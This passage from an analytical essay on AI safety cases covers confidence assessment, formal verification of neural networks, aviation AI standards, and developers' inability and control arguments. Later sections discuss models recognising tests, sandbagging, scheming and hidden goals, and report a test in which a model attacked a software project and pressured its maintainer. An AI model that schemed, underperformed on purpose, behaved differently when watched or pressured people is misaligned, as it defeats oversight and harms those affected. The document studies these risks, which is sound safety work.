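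A finished case must have no open defeaters. Its authors have to refute each one or accept it as a residual risk, and they can keep the refuted ones in the file so that later reviewers can see which doubts they have addressed. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to eliminate all but negligible risks, so a developer could not just write "the model may be deceiving its users" under residual risks and call the case complete. It would have to show that the remaining risk is negligible, or else change the claim or the system.

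Full cases are often long, so evaluators write a short summary called a sentencing statement. It sets out why the people deploying the system should believe it is safe, and where and how they may use it. For the assistant, evaluators might approve errands in English with a daily payment limit of £200, and add that nobody has established whether the model behaves differently in tests. If they left out that last part, the people most likely to rely on the summary might not learn of the doubt.

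### How safe, and how sure

Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that answer. For example, the assessors might be 95 per cent sure that the system has less than one failure in a billion hours. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster's predictions. A forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20 can be 95 per cent confident in a forecast of sun.

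Merging the two judgements into one number can hide an unverified property completely. Imagine two assistants that each run a million errands a day. Long experience shows that the first acts against its user once in 1,000 errands. The second almost certainly does so only once in a million, but the assessors see a one in 1,000 chance that it has a hidden goal and will act against its user every time. Its average failure rate is

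0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001,

the same as the first assistant's. The first causes about 1,000 failures a day, which its developer can count, compensate and try to reduce. The second will most likely cause about one a day, but there is a small chance that it will cause a million. Its developer needs better evidence about hidden goals, or a guard that works even if the model has one. Someone who sees only "one in 1,000" would not know that anybody had raised the possibility.

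A developer can also make a weaker claim in order to hold it with more confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a weaker claim that caps the probability of a given amount of harm, in which the evidence may justify much more confidence. If companies publish their claims without stating their confidence in them, the company with the strongest claim will look the safest.

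Confidence in a case may be too complicated to express as one number. Murugesan and colleagues (2024) report in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* that users of Assurance 2.0 look at a case from three angles: the argument for it, the challenges to it, and the doubts that remain.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because dividing 5 per cent total doubt among seven components allows about 0.7 per cent for each. A case with 100 components would need 99.95 per cent for each. They thought even 99.3 per cent would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future. The requirement would be lower if several different lines of argument supported the same claim, since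 the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

### What the decision maker does not understand

A thorough record of doubts is of little use if the person who approves the system cannot follow it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents could produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody really understands. They propose that decision makers write a statement, structured as a small assurance case, about their own understanding of the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why they are considering that decision rather than another.

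The statement includes a register of what the decision maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand something and whether their decision depends on understanding it. For example, a manager may not know how a model works internally but need only its test results, in which case the gap can stay in the register with no further action. If the decision depends on the missing knowledge, the manager must fill the gap, give reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or not decide.

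The researchers also look for false simplifications and ask whether they are "true enough" for the decision. For example, an engineer planning a safe distance between a robot and workers might be able to treat the robot's arm as perfectly rigid if it bends by only a millimetre. A simplification that isn't true enough may become a defeater.

A team of four spent 12 weeks trying the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people and which wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The team played the roles of expert and decision maker. They started from a published Google DeepMind argument that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. That argument relied partly on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp would not get with the model.

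The team found four simplifications in the argument, none of them accurate enough. One was that an AI and a person are equally able to act unnoticed. The team recorded three as defeaters and replaced the fourth, which was that oversight designed for people works as well on an AI. They planned new controls, including physical limits on the robots that no software could override. They also changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

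The register revealed a basic problem with RobotCorp's safety case, which claimed that the agent had less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm within three months. The person studying the decision recorded that it depended on this figure and that they did not understand at all where the figure came from. The team separately noted in its list of defeaters that nobody had derived the figure.

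Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the method is an effective way to improve a system and its safety case, and the RobotCorp example supports that. It provides much less evidence about whether the method improves decision makers' understanding. The team devised tests of this, such as planting an error in the case to see whether the decision maker finds it, but nobody took them. The team also had no evidence yet that the new controls worked, and did not assess the remaining risk or their overall confidence. The method's developer supported the trial, and no second team worked on the same case with ordinary methods for comparison.

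### Confirmation bias and false precision

Recording doubts helps only if people look for them honestly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She thinks engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

The Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise. A form with spaces for assumptions and residual risks would probably not have helped, because the people filling it in did not expect to find anything serious.

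Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and worry that AI developers could start writing them too. They also discuss an objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development. This reply answers the objection only for developers who start the case early and let it change their plans.

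In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen proposed techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that the techniques could give implausible results. For instance, a hypothetical method might average engineers' confidence in their control of ten hazards. If they are 99 per cent confident about nine and have ignored the tenth, a fuel leak near a hot pipe, which counts as zero, the average is still 89 per cent. Multiplying the figures would give zero, which is more sensible here. But under multiplication, splitting one claim into ten and giving each the original 99 per cent would lower the result to 90 per cent, although the evidence has not changed.

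A plausible answer on one example is weak evidence that a technique works, though these counterexamples don't prove that every calculation is useless. Bloomfield and Rushby call the available ways of assessing a case's probability from outside "fairly weak" and think they are mainly useful for matching effort to risk. In their method, a high probability cannot make up for an unanswered defeater.

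Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, so that others could reproduce the results. This makes it easier to check how the panel reached its figures, but the panel may well make the same mistake in every run.

### Counter-cases and outside challengers

The main reply to Leveson is to make disagreement part of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite of the main claim. A counter-case for the email assistant would argue that the assistant will make unconfirmed payments in real use. The people writing it would look for signs that the model recognises tests, kinds of errand that the testers missed, and failures in similar products. If they searched hard and found little, that would support the original claim better than the confidence of the people who made it.

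The Nimrod Review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to shift attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The new name would probably not have changed much if the same people had written the documents under the same pressures.

Authors who choose their own defeaters can pick ones they know how to refute. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company, with the explicit job of finding flaws. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they may know less about the system and depend on the company for access. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but the Nimrod Review found that the adviser signed off the contractor's reports without reading or properly checking them. An outside challenge is worth more if the company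 publishes what the challengers examined and which of their objections remain open.

Under the method, decision makers also investigate their own unease, and if it persists, it becomes a defeater. One participant in the RobotCorp trial, for example, wrote that the oversight argument looked so complete that it made them wary. Unease is subjective, but treating it this way lets people raise a doubt before they can explain it fully.

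AI raises a further problem for independent review, because the system under assessment may help write the evidence. RobotCorp's agent could describe its own code changes persuasively or write tests that miss its own mistakes. The fictional safety case therefore gives no weight to anything the agent writes unless someone establishes it independently. It also bars the agent from working on the safety case. The team recorded a defeater against that rule too, because it was only a policy so far and the company might not notice a breach.

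## Whether proof and development assurance can be applied to frontier models

Developers would rather resolve a doubt about a model than record it. The seL4 team resolves doubts by proof, and makers of aircraft software do so by development assurance. Researchers and regulators have begun to extend both methods to machine learning, with some success for small networks that do one narrow job. Neither method comes close to showing that an email assistant will not act against its users.

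### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proof comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, which needs three parts:

- A safety specification states mathematically which effects of the system are acceptable.
- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
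- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. It produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure.

Without a world model, a verifier can only prove claims about how a system's inputs relate to its outputs, such as "The assistant never issues a payment order unless the user has pressed Confirm." Proving a claim about outcomes, such as "The user never loses money to a fraudulent shop," requires a model of what shops do after they receive the money.

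Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated attacks on the system at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 requires a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed. They think a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher, which the usual testing of frontier models does not reach. The top level for specifications requires encoding everything people might want in every context, which nobody knows how to do.

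The verifier can act as a guard that checks each of the AI model's outputs, such as a proposed payment, and rejects any it cannot prove safe. It doesn't have to analyse the model itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add to testing. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. This example supports theory more than proof, because bridge engineers use approximate models and generous safety margins and don't prove that a bridge will stand.

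### Modelling the world

Critics of the plan doubt that anyone can write the world model. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless would require a model of the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated about 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

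The critics also point out that no drone, car or DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, even though a company that could offer one would have a huge advantage over its competitors. If such a proof did exist, the buyer would still need to know that it describes the machine they bought, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which model is answering.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it meets it in the real world with probability at least

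(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this comes to about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and 37 per cent over 10,000. Nobody can prove the value of ε. It has to be estimated from observation, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that evidence.

They suggest that the model need not predict human behaviour precisely. It can allow for a range of actions, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever one a person takes. This approach is sound, but it can leave few useful safety properties that can be proved. For example, if the model allows for the user pressing Confirm on anything, no verifier can show that the user will never lose money to a fraudulent shop.

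They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while the world model has to cover all of them. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Still, some claims need far fewer assumptions than others. To show that the assistant cannot spend more than £200 a day, its developer needs a model of the payment system but not of the user's life.

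The plan to use proof is most convincing for narrow claims. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in permitted places. Tegmark and Omohundro, two of those colleagues, want to start with simple parts such as sensors and memory chips, prove that each meets its specification, and build larger systems from them. Supporters answer the objection that the plan lacks precedents by saying that engineers can design new machines to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify existing ones.

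Narrow claims leave out much of what people fear, though. We can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other, but nobody knows how to specify that it will never trigger an undiscovered fault in a stranger's server by sending requests that look ordinary. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it. The paper also describes a more ambitious system that would judge whether any sequence could have harmful uses, and the critics' objection seems right for that system.

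### The steps around a proof

Bloomfield and Rushby treat guaranteed safe AI as an exception among AI safety proposals, most of which rely on weak assurance. But they find that guaranteed safe AI includes only three of the eight steps they list in the usual development of a critical system.

| Step | For the email assistant | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment | Users, banks, shops and fraudsters | Yes |
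| State what the system should do | Answer email and make purchases | No |
| Analyse the hazards | Find the ways in which an errand could harm someone | No |
| Set safety requirements | No payment without confirmation | Yes |
| Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard | No |
| Specify how the system works | Which component requests a payment and which sends it | No |
| Verify the system | Show that it meets the safety requirements | Yes |
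| Write the assurance case | Argue that all these steps were good enough | No |

They think hazard analysis, validation and the assurance case are the most important steps and the most likely to fail. They accept that the plan may include the missing steps implicitly, but they want it to address them explicitly. Suppose a team proves that the assistant never makes a payment without confirmation, and a fraudulent email then persuades it to forward the user's bank password. The proof is still correct, but the user loses money because nobody listed disclosing passwords as a hazard, and no verifier would have detected the omission.

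### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Neural-network verification has an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A tool must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

The leading tools combine two techniques, bounding a network's output and splitting the problem into cases. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two units. One outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −x. The network adds the two outputs, and the tool has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the tool first finds that the sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. It then splits the range of inputs. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is negative,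 the first unit does. In both cases the sum is at most 1, so the property holds for every input.

Each further split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of this work by calculating tighter bounds, but they still run out of time on hard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about image classifiers. It failed to finish about 5 per cent of them.

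The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for nine standard control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within its safety limits |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its classification |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys ten rules |
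| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to pixels do not change the answer |

The control problems are the closest to guaranteed safe AI. They combine the network with a mathematical model of the system it controls, and the tool has to prove safety for every state in a bounded region. This is feasible partly because two to six numbers describe the whole state.

The sentence classifier shows how much a proof about language can leave out. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that takes those numbers as input. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that the network classifies everything in the box correctly. If a user's wording falls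 outside every box, the proof doesn't apply.

Frontier language models are generally transformers, which are difficult to verify. The competition includes two small transformers that classify images. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification easier, and the networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and solved 3,164 problems. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check, as seL4's prover already can. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

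*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The researchers tried to certify that tiny changes to the numbers representing the prompt would not change the model's choice of next word. At their main setting, they certified 54 per cent of 50 samples. When they widened the safety margin to eliminate false certificates, the figure fell to 40 per cent.

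A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2. Faster methods may close some of that gap, but the property would still be little use to the email assistant's developer. It covers only slight shifts in the numbers of one email, and the assistant will have to handle other emails.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) consider existing formal verification techniques "not readily applicable" to large language models. They instead try to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. There are too many possible answers to check them all, so the researchers search the partial answers most likely to turn harmful and add up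 the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least this total.

That is a rigorous lower bound on how dangerous the model is, but showing that the model is safe enough requires an upper bound. The researchers get an upper bound from random sampling, which has the same limits as the 3/n rule. Both bounds also depend on a classifier or a person to decide which answers are harmful.

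### When AI writes the proofs

AI models now write machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes verification less expensive. seL4's proof of functional correctness took 25 person-years, which few companies could pay for. AI has also started to write the verifiers. Vibecheck, which finished second in VNN-COMP 2026 and gave no wrong answers, was "vibe coded", meaning that a person described the program and an AI wrote most of it.

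A simple, trusted program can check a finished proof, so it doesn't matter much whether a person or an AI wrote it. Somebody still has to make sure that the theorem is the right one. In mathematics this is usually the easy part, because the conjecture existed before anyone tried to prove it. No such formal statement exists for "does not act against its users", and a more powerful prover would not supply one.

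Making proofs easier to produce could even make people more likely to rely on a bad specification. An AI that has to write a payment program and prove that it never pays without confirmation could write one that never pays at all. The proof would pass, and the user would discover the problem when a bill was overdue.

AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise them, and to find cases that two candidate specifications treat differently. Suppose one candidate forbids payments that the user has not confirmed, and another forbids spending more than the user agreed to. An AI might notice that a subscription's price can rise after the user has confirmed it, and that only the first rule would allow the higher payment. Finding such a case is valuable, but a person still has to choose between the rules.

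A frontier model sometimes makes mistakes, so no prover can show that it never does. The developer may be able to prove a "never" claim only about a larger system in which a guard stops the model's mistakes from causing harm. Proofs that take little effort are useful here because they make it practical to verify the guard and to repeat the proof after every change.

### Development assurance without readable code

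Development assurance relies on people being able to read the design and trace it back to the requirements, but nobody can identify which of a frontier model's weights make an email assistant ask the user before making a payment.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a study by the AI committee of the standards body SAE International, examines why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The committee works with EUROCAE, a European standards organisation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard, identifies two obstacles. People cannot directly understand the complex design of a machine-learning model, and they cannot trace its machine-produced details back to the system's purpose.

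Measures of test coverage are also meaningless for a language model, because a single prompt can run nearly all of its code. One test would therefore almost meet DO-178C's requirement to run every statement, but the developer would have learned almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

Engineers could instead treat each unit in the network as a decision and test it both on and off. This is easy, but the network's behaviour depends on combinations of units, and there are far too many combinations to test. In aircraft software, the measurement also exposes unwanted code, but it cannot do that in a network because no requirement explains any individual weight.

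Development assurance still works for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that prompts the user to confirm a payment. For the model itself, the European aviation regulator, EASA, has developed a substitute called learning assurance. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, EASA asks developers to manage their data so that it is correct, complete and representative. It also uses the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work.

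One of EASA's examples is a system that uses a camera to guide a landing. A team could divide the landing conditions into, say, five distances, four kinds of light and four kinds of weather, and check that it has enough images of each of the 80 combinations. The developer of an email assistant could sort tasks by language and type, but has no comparable list of everything people might ask for in an email.

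### What aviation's rules leave out

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. It wants them to fit the European Union's AI Act and maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules cover systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples, and that either assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2).

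The rules were still unfinished in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its concept paper to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also added Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person responsible may be somewhere else or not present at all. EASA's guidance covers systems that do specific jobs in defined settings and excludes artificial general intelligence.

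ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), the standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, is narrower still. As of draft 7, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. The standard leaves out information security and human factors. Developers cannot use it above level C, so it does not cover software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

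The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot. In August 2025 it hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed that date. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

Under the draft, engineers assess the model and the data processing it needs as a unit, and follow the usual standards for everything outside it. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This departs from DO-178C, which focuses on correctness and assigns software no failure rate. The departure makes sense for a component that is expected to make some errors.

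The restriction to level C also keeps machine learning roughly to functions whose failure rates are practical to measure. The FAA's limit for major failure conditions is one per 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, about 300,000 hours without a failure would support a claim to meet that limit, or 300 hours on each of a thousand units. Supporting the same claim for catastrophic conditions would take 10,000 times as long.

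A frontier model falls outside the draft standard because its training typically includes reinforcement learning, it has no bounded job, and the harms that worry people most are well above level C. A committee writing its first standard naturally starts with the simplest case, so these exclusions don't show that frontier models are unsafe. But a developer cannot cite aviation's standards as support for a use that aviation's experts have left out.

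### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a processor, an AI model might behave better during a test if it notices that the situation is artificial. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing cannot easily rule out the possibility that a model looks for signs found only in tests and behaves well when it sees them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this problem is growing. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with several models. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test.

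Newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at spotting the institute's scenario, and the replays cannot easily separate the two explanations. When the testers told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. This suggests that awareness of the test did not fully explain the original behaviour, although the model may not have believed the testers.

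OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. Such signs weaken the assumption that a model's test results will carry over to real use, though they don't prove that it behaves worse there.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Developers can make tests more realistic, replay real tasks with users' permission, and monitor the model after release. They can also use a guard that limits what the model's outputs can do. Proof has a clear advantage over testing here, because a proof that no payment leaves the system without confirmation, whatever the model outputs, holds even if the model recognised the tests.

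### Short service lives

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, and seL4's developers have kept records of its defects since 2009. AI companies replace their models much faster, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within months. By the time a developer has gathered a good record for one model, many of its users may have moved to the next.

Popular models do get a lot of use in that time. At 10 million errands a day, the email assistant would complete 600 million in two months, which is more trials than any tester could run. If none of them failed, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below five in a billion.

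But heavy use doesn't guarantee varied use, since two months may include no tax deadline, no election and no new kind of fraud. Users may also miss some failures, especially deception.

### The case that the differences are of degree

Ordinary machines can also behave differently under test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Even when nobody intends it, software can have bugs that disappear when an engineer attaches a debugging tool, because the tool changes the program's timing.

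Aviation also relies on pilots, who can tell when they are being tested. Most of them probably fly more carefully when an examiner is in the cockpit. Nobody can trace a pilot's judgement to a requirement, and the FAA does not try to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. Instead, airlines train pilots, check them regularly, put two in the cockpit and review data from ordinary flights. An AI developer could do much the same with a model.

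One view is that a frontier model is just a less predictable component, and that engineers already know how to build systems from parts they cannot fully verify. No one fully understands a modern processor, for example. Manufacturers test processors heavily and publish lists of known faults, but the Meltdown attack still exploited a weakness that had been in many chips for years. The seL4 developers explicitly assume that the hardware works.

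This argument has considerable merit, but models differ from pilots in two ways. Examiners have known other people all their lives, so they can guess how a pilot who does well in a test will behave on an ordinary day, but they have no such experience with a new model. A rare weakness in one pilot is also unlikely to affect the whole airline, because pilots differ from one another, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. An email that fools one assistant will therefore probably fool millions, and using a second copy as a co-pilot would add little safety.

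Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the tests, so an investigator who obtained the software could find that code and show what it did. Training may produce the same behaviour in a model without anyone intending it, and investigators have no comparable code to read.

Differences of degree can also decide whether a method works. Testing can support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 but not one in a billion. How much the differences matter depends on which component the claim relies on. If the bank enforces the £200 daily limit, the claim that the assistant cannot spend more relies on the bank's software, and engineers can treat the model like any other unreliable part. By contrast, the claim that the model has no hidden goal relies on the model alone.

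## How AI developers' safety cases treat what they cannot verify

Developers have no good way to show that a model has no hidden goal, so in most of their published arguments they claim instead that a hidden goal would do little harm, either because the model lacks the ability to act on it or because something else would stop it. Each of these arguments relies on a different premise that nobody can fully verify.

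### Four arguments from 2024

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. The table applies them to the claim that the email assistant will not empty a user's bank account.

| Argument | Applied to the email assistant | Unverified premise |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not empty the account even if it tried | Testing drew out the model's full capability |
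| Control | It might try, but a guard would stop it | The testers attacked the guard as cleverly as the model could |
| Trustworthiness | It could get past the guard but will not try | The model behaves in use as it did in tests |
| Deference | A trusted AI adviser judges the assistant safe | The adviser is honest and competent on this question |

Many writers now call the third kind an alignment argument. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that safety cases for frontier AI are usually based on inability, control and alignment arguments.

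Developers have to move down the table as their models improve. In 2024, inability was the natural place to start, and Buhl and colleagues used it in their sketch of a case about events that kill a thousand or more people. But an inability argument requires an upper bound on what a model can do, and a test gives only a lower bound. If the assistant fails in all 50 attempts to break into a copy of a bank's server, another team might still succeed with better instructions, more time or a little extra training.

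Testers try hard to make the model succeed, which they call elicitation, and developers add a safety margin for later improvements. The margin works if those improvements are about as large as earlier ones. It doesn't help much if the model is deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging", because its real ability could then be far above its score. If the premise that elicitation worked is false, the model may still be unable to do the harm, but the safety case no longer gives any reason to think so.

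The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows when a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. A model that tests below High needs no such safeguards, so if testing fails to elicit its full capabilities, the argument could be wrong and the safeguards missing too. OpenAI has largely lost that argument for hacking, a change that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August.

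### Google DeepMind's inability case

The most explicit published inability case is by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns harm from scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Write H for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it is as stealthy as the best humans", and A for "it knows enough about itself and its situation". The argument is then:

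1. H requires both S and A.
2. The model lacks S or lacks A.
3. Therefore, not H.

The argument is valid and somewhat robust, since its conclusion holds if the model lacks just one of the two abilities. The evidence for step 2 is the model's poor results on proxy tasks, which are simpler stand-ins for what a scheming model would have to do. Inferring a lack of ability from those results relies on the elicitation premise. Phuong and colleagues write that a model that does not succeed on the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming in real deployment. That wording is strong for a conclusion that depends on how well the testers drew out the model's ability.

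The protection is also weaker than it looks, because both sets of tests depend on elicitation. Suppose the model has both abilities, and each set has a 5 per cent chance of missing the one it measures. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing both would be 0.25 per cent. If they have a common cause, such as the model underperforming on both sets, the chance could be close to 5 per cent.

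*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside team's review of the case. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and its dependence on tests, but found serious problems, many of which were unrelated to elicitation.

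Step 1 was poorly supported. DeepMind argued that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind said that oversight of employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled.

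They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Of these examples, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' standard for severe harm. DeepMind's paper did not define the term, so the reviewers set the financial threshold at losses above $1 billion. They put CrowdStrike's damage at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half the threshold. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents and that its case is about scheming. But if an honest mistake can pass the usual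 checks, a deliberate act probably doesn't need the stealth of the best humans to pass them. If step 1 is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the tests measured the model's abilities perfectly.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a small research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. A model that drafts research notes would need very different evidence from one that edits Android's code.

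The case also did not specify what would invalidate it, and the reviewers wanted it to include an argument about what observed behaviour would do so. They thought this especially important because situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make a product more useful. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks these abilities may therefore be working to improve them.

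A safety case for one model can also miss harm that develops across several. The reviewers worry that today's model could weaken a company's safety systems in ways its successor could exploit. This could happen without scheming, if staff came to rely too much on AI and checked less. The first model might pass an inability test without hiding any abilities while the company became less able to control the second.

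Some of the criticism concerns form. The reviewers used a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, and counted the "or" in step 2 as a breach of its rules, although the step is logically acceptable. They also had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. They could not tell whether the case influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. If it was research, some of the gaps are easier to excuse, but then the public doesn't know what argument the company relied on instead.

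### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has used a different format. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as updated in May 2025, to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

Later that year, the company published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals, and also that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. The company did not consider these points sufficient, so it also examined specific ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe.

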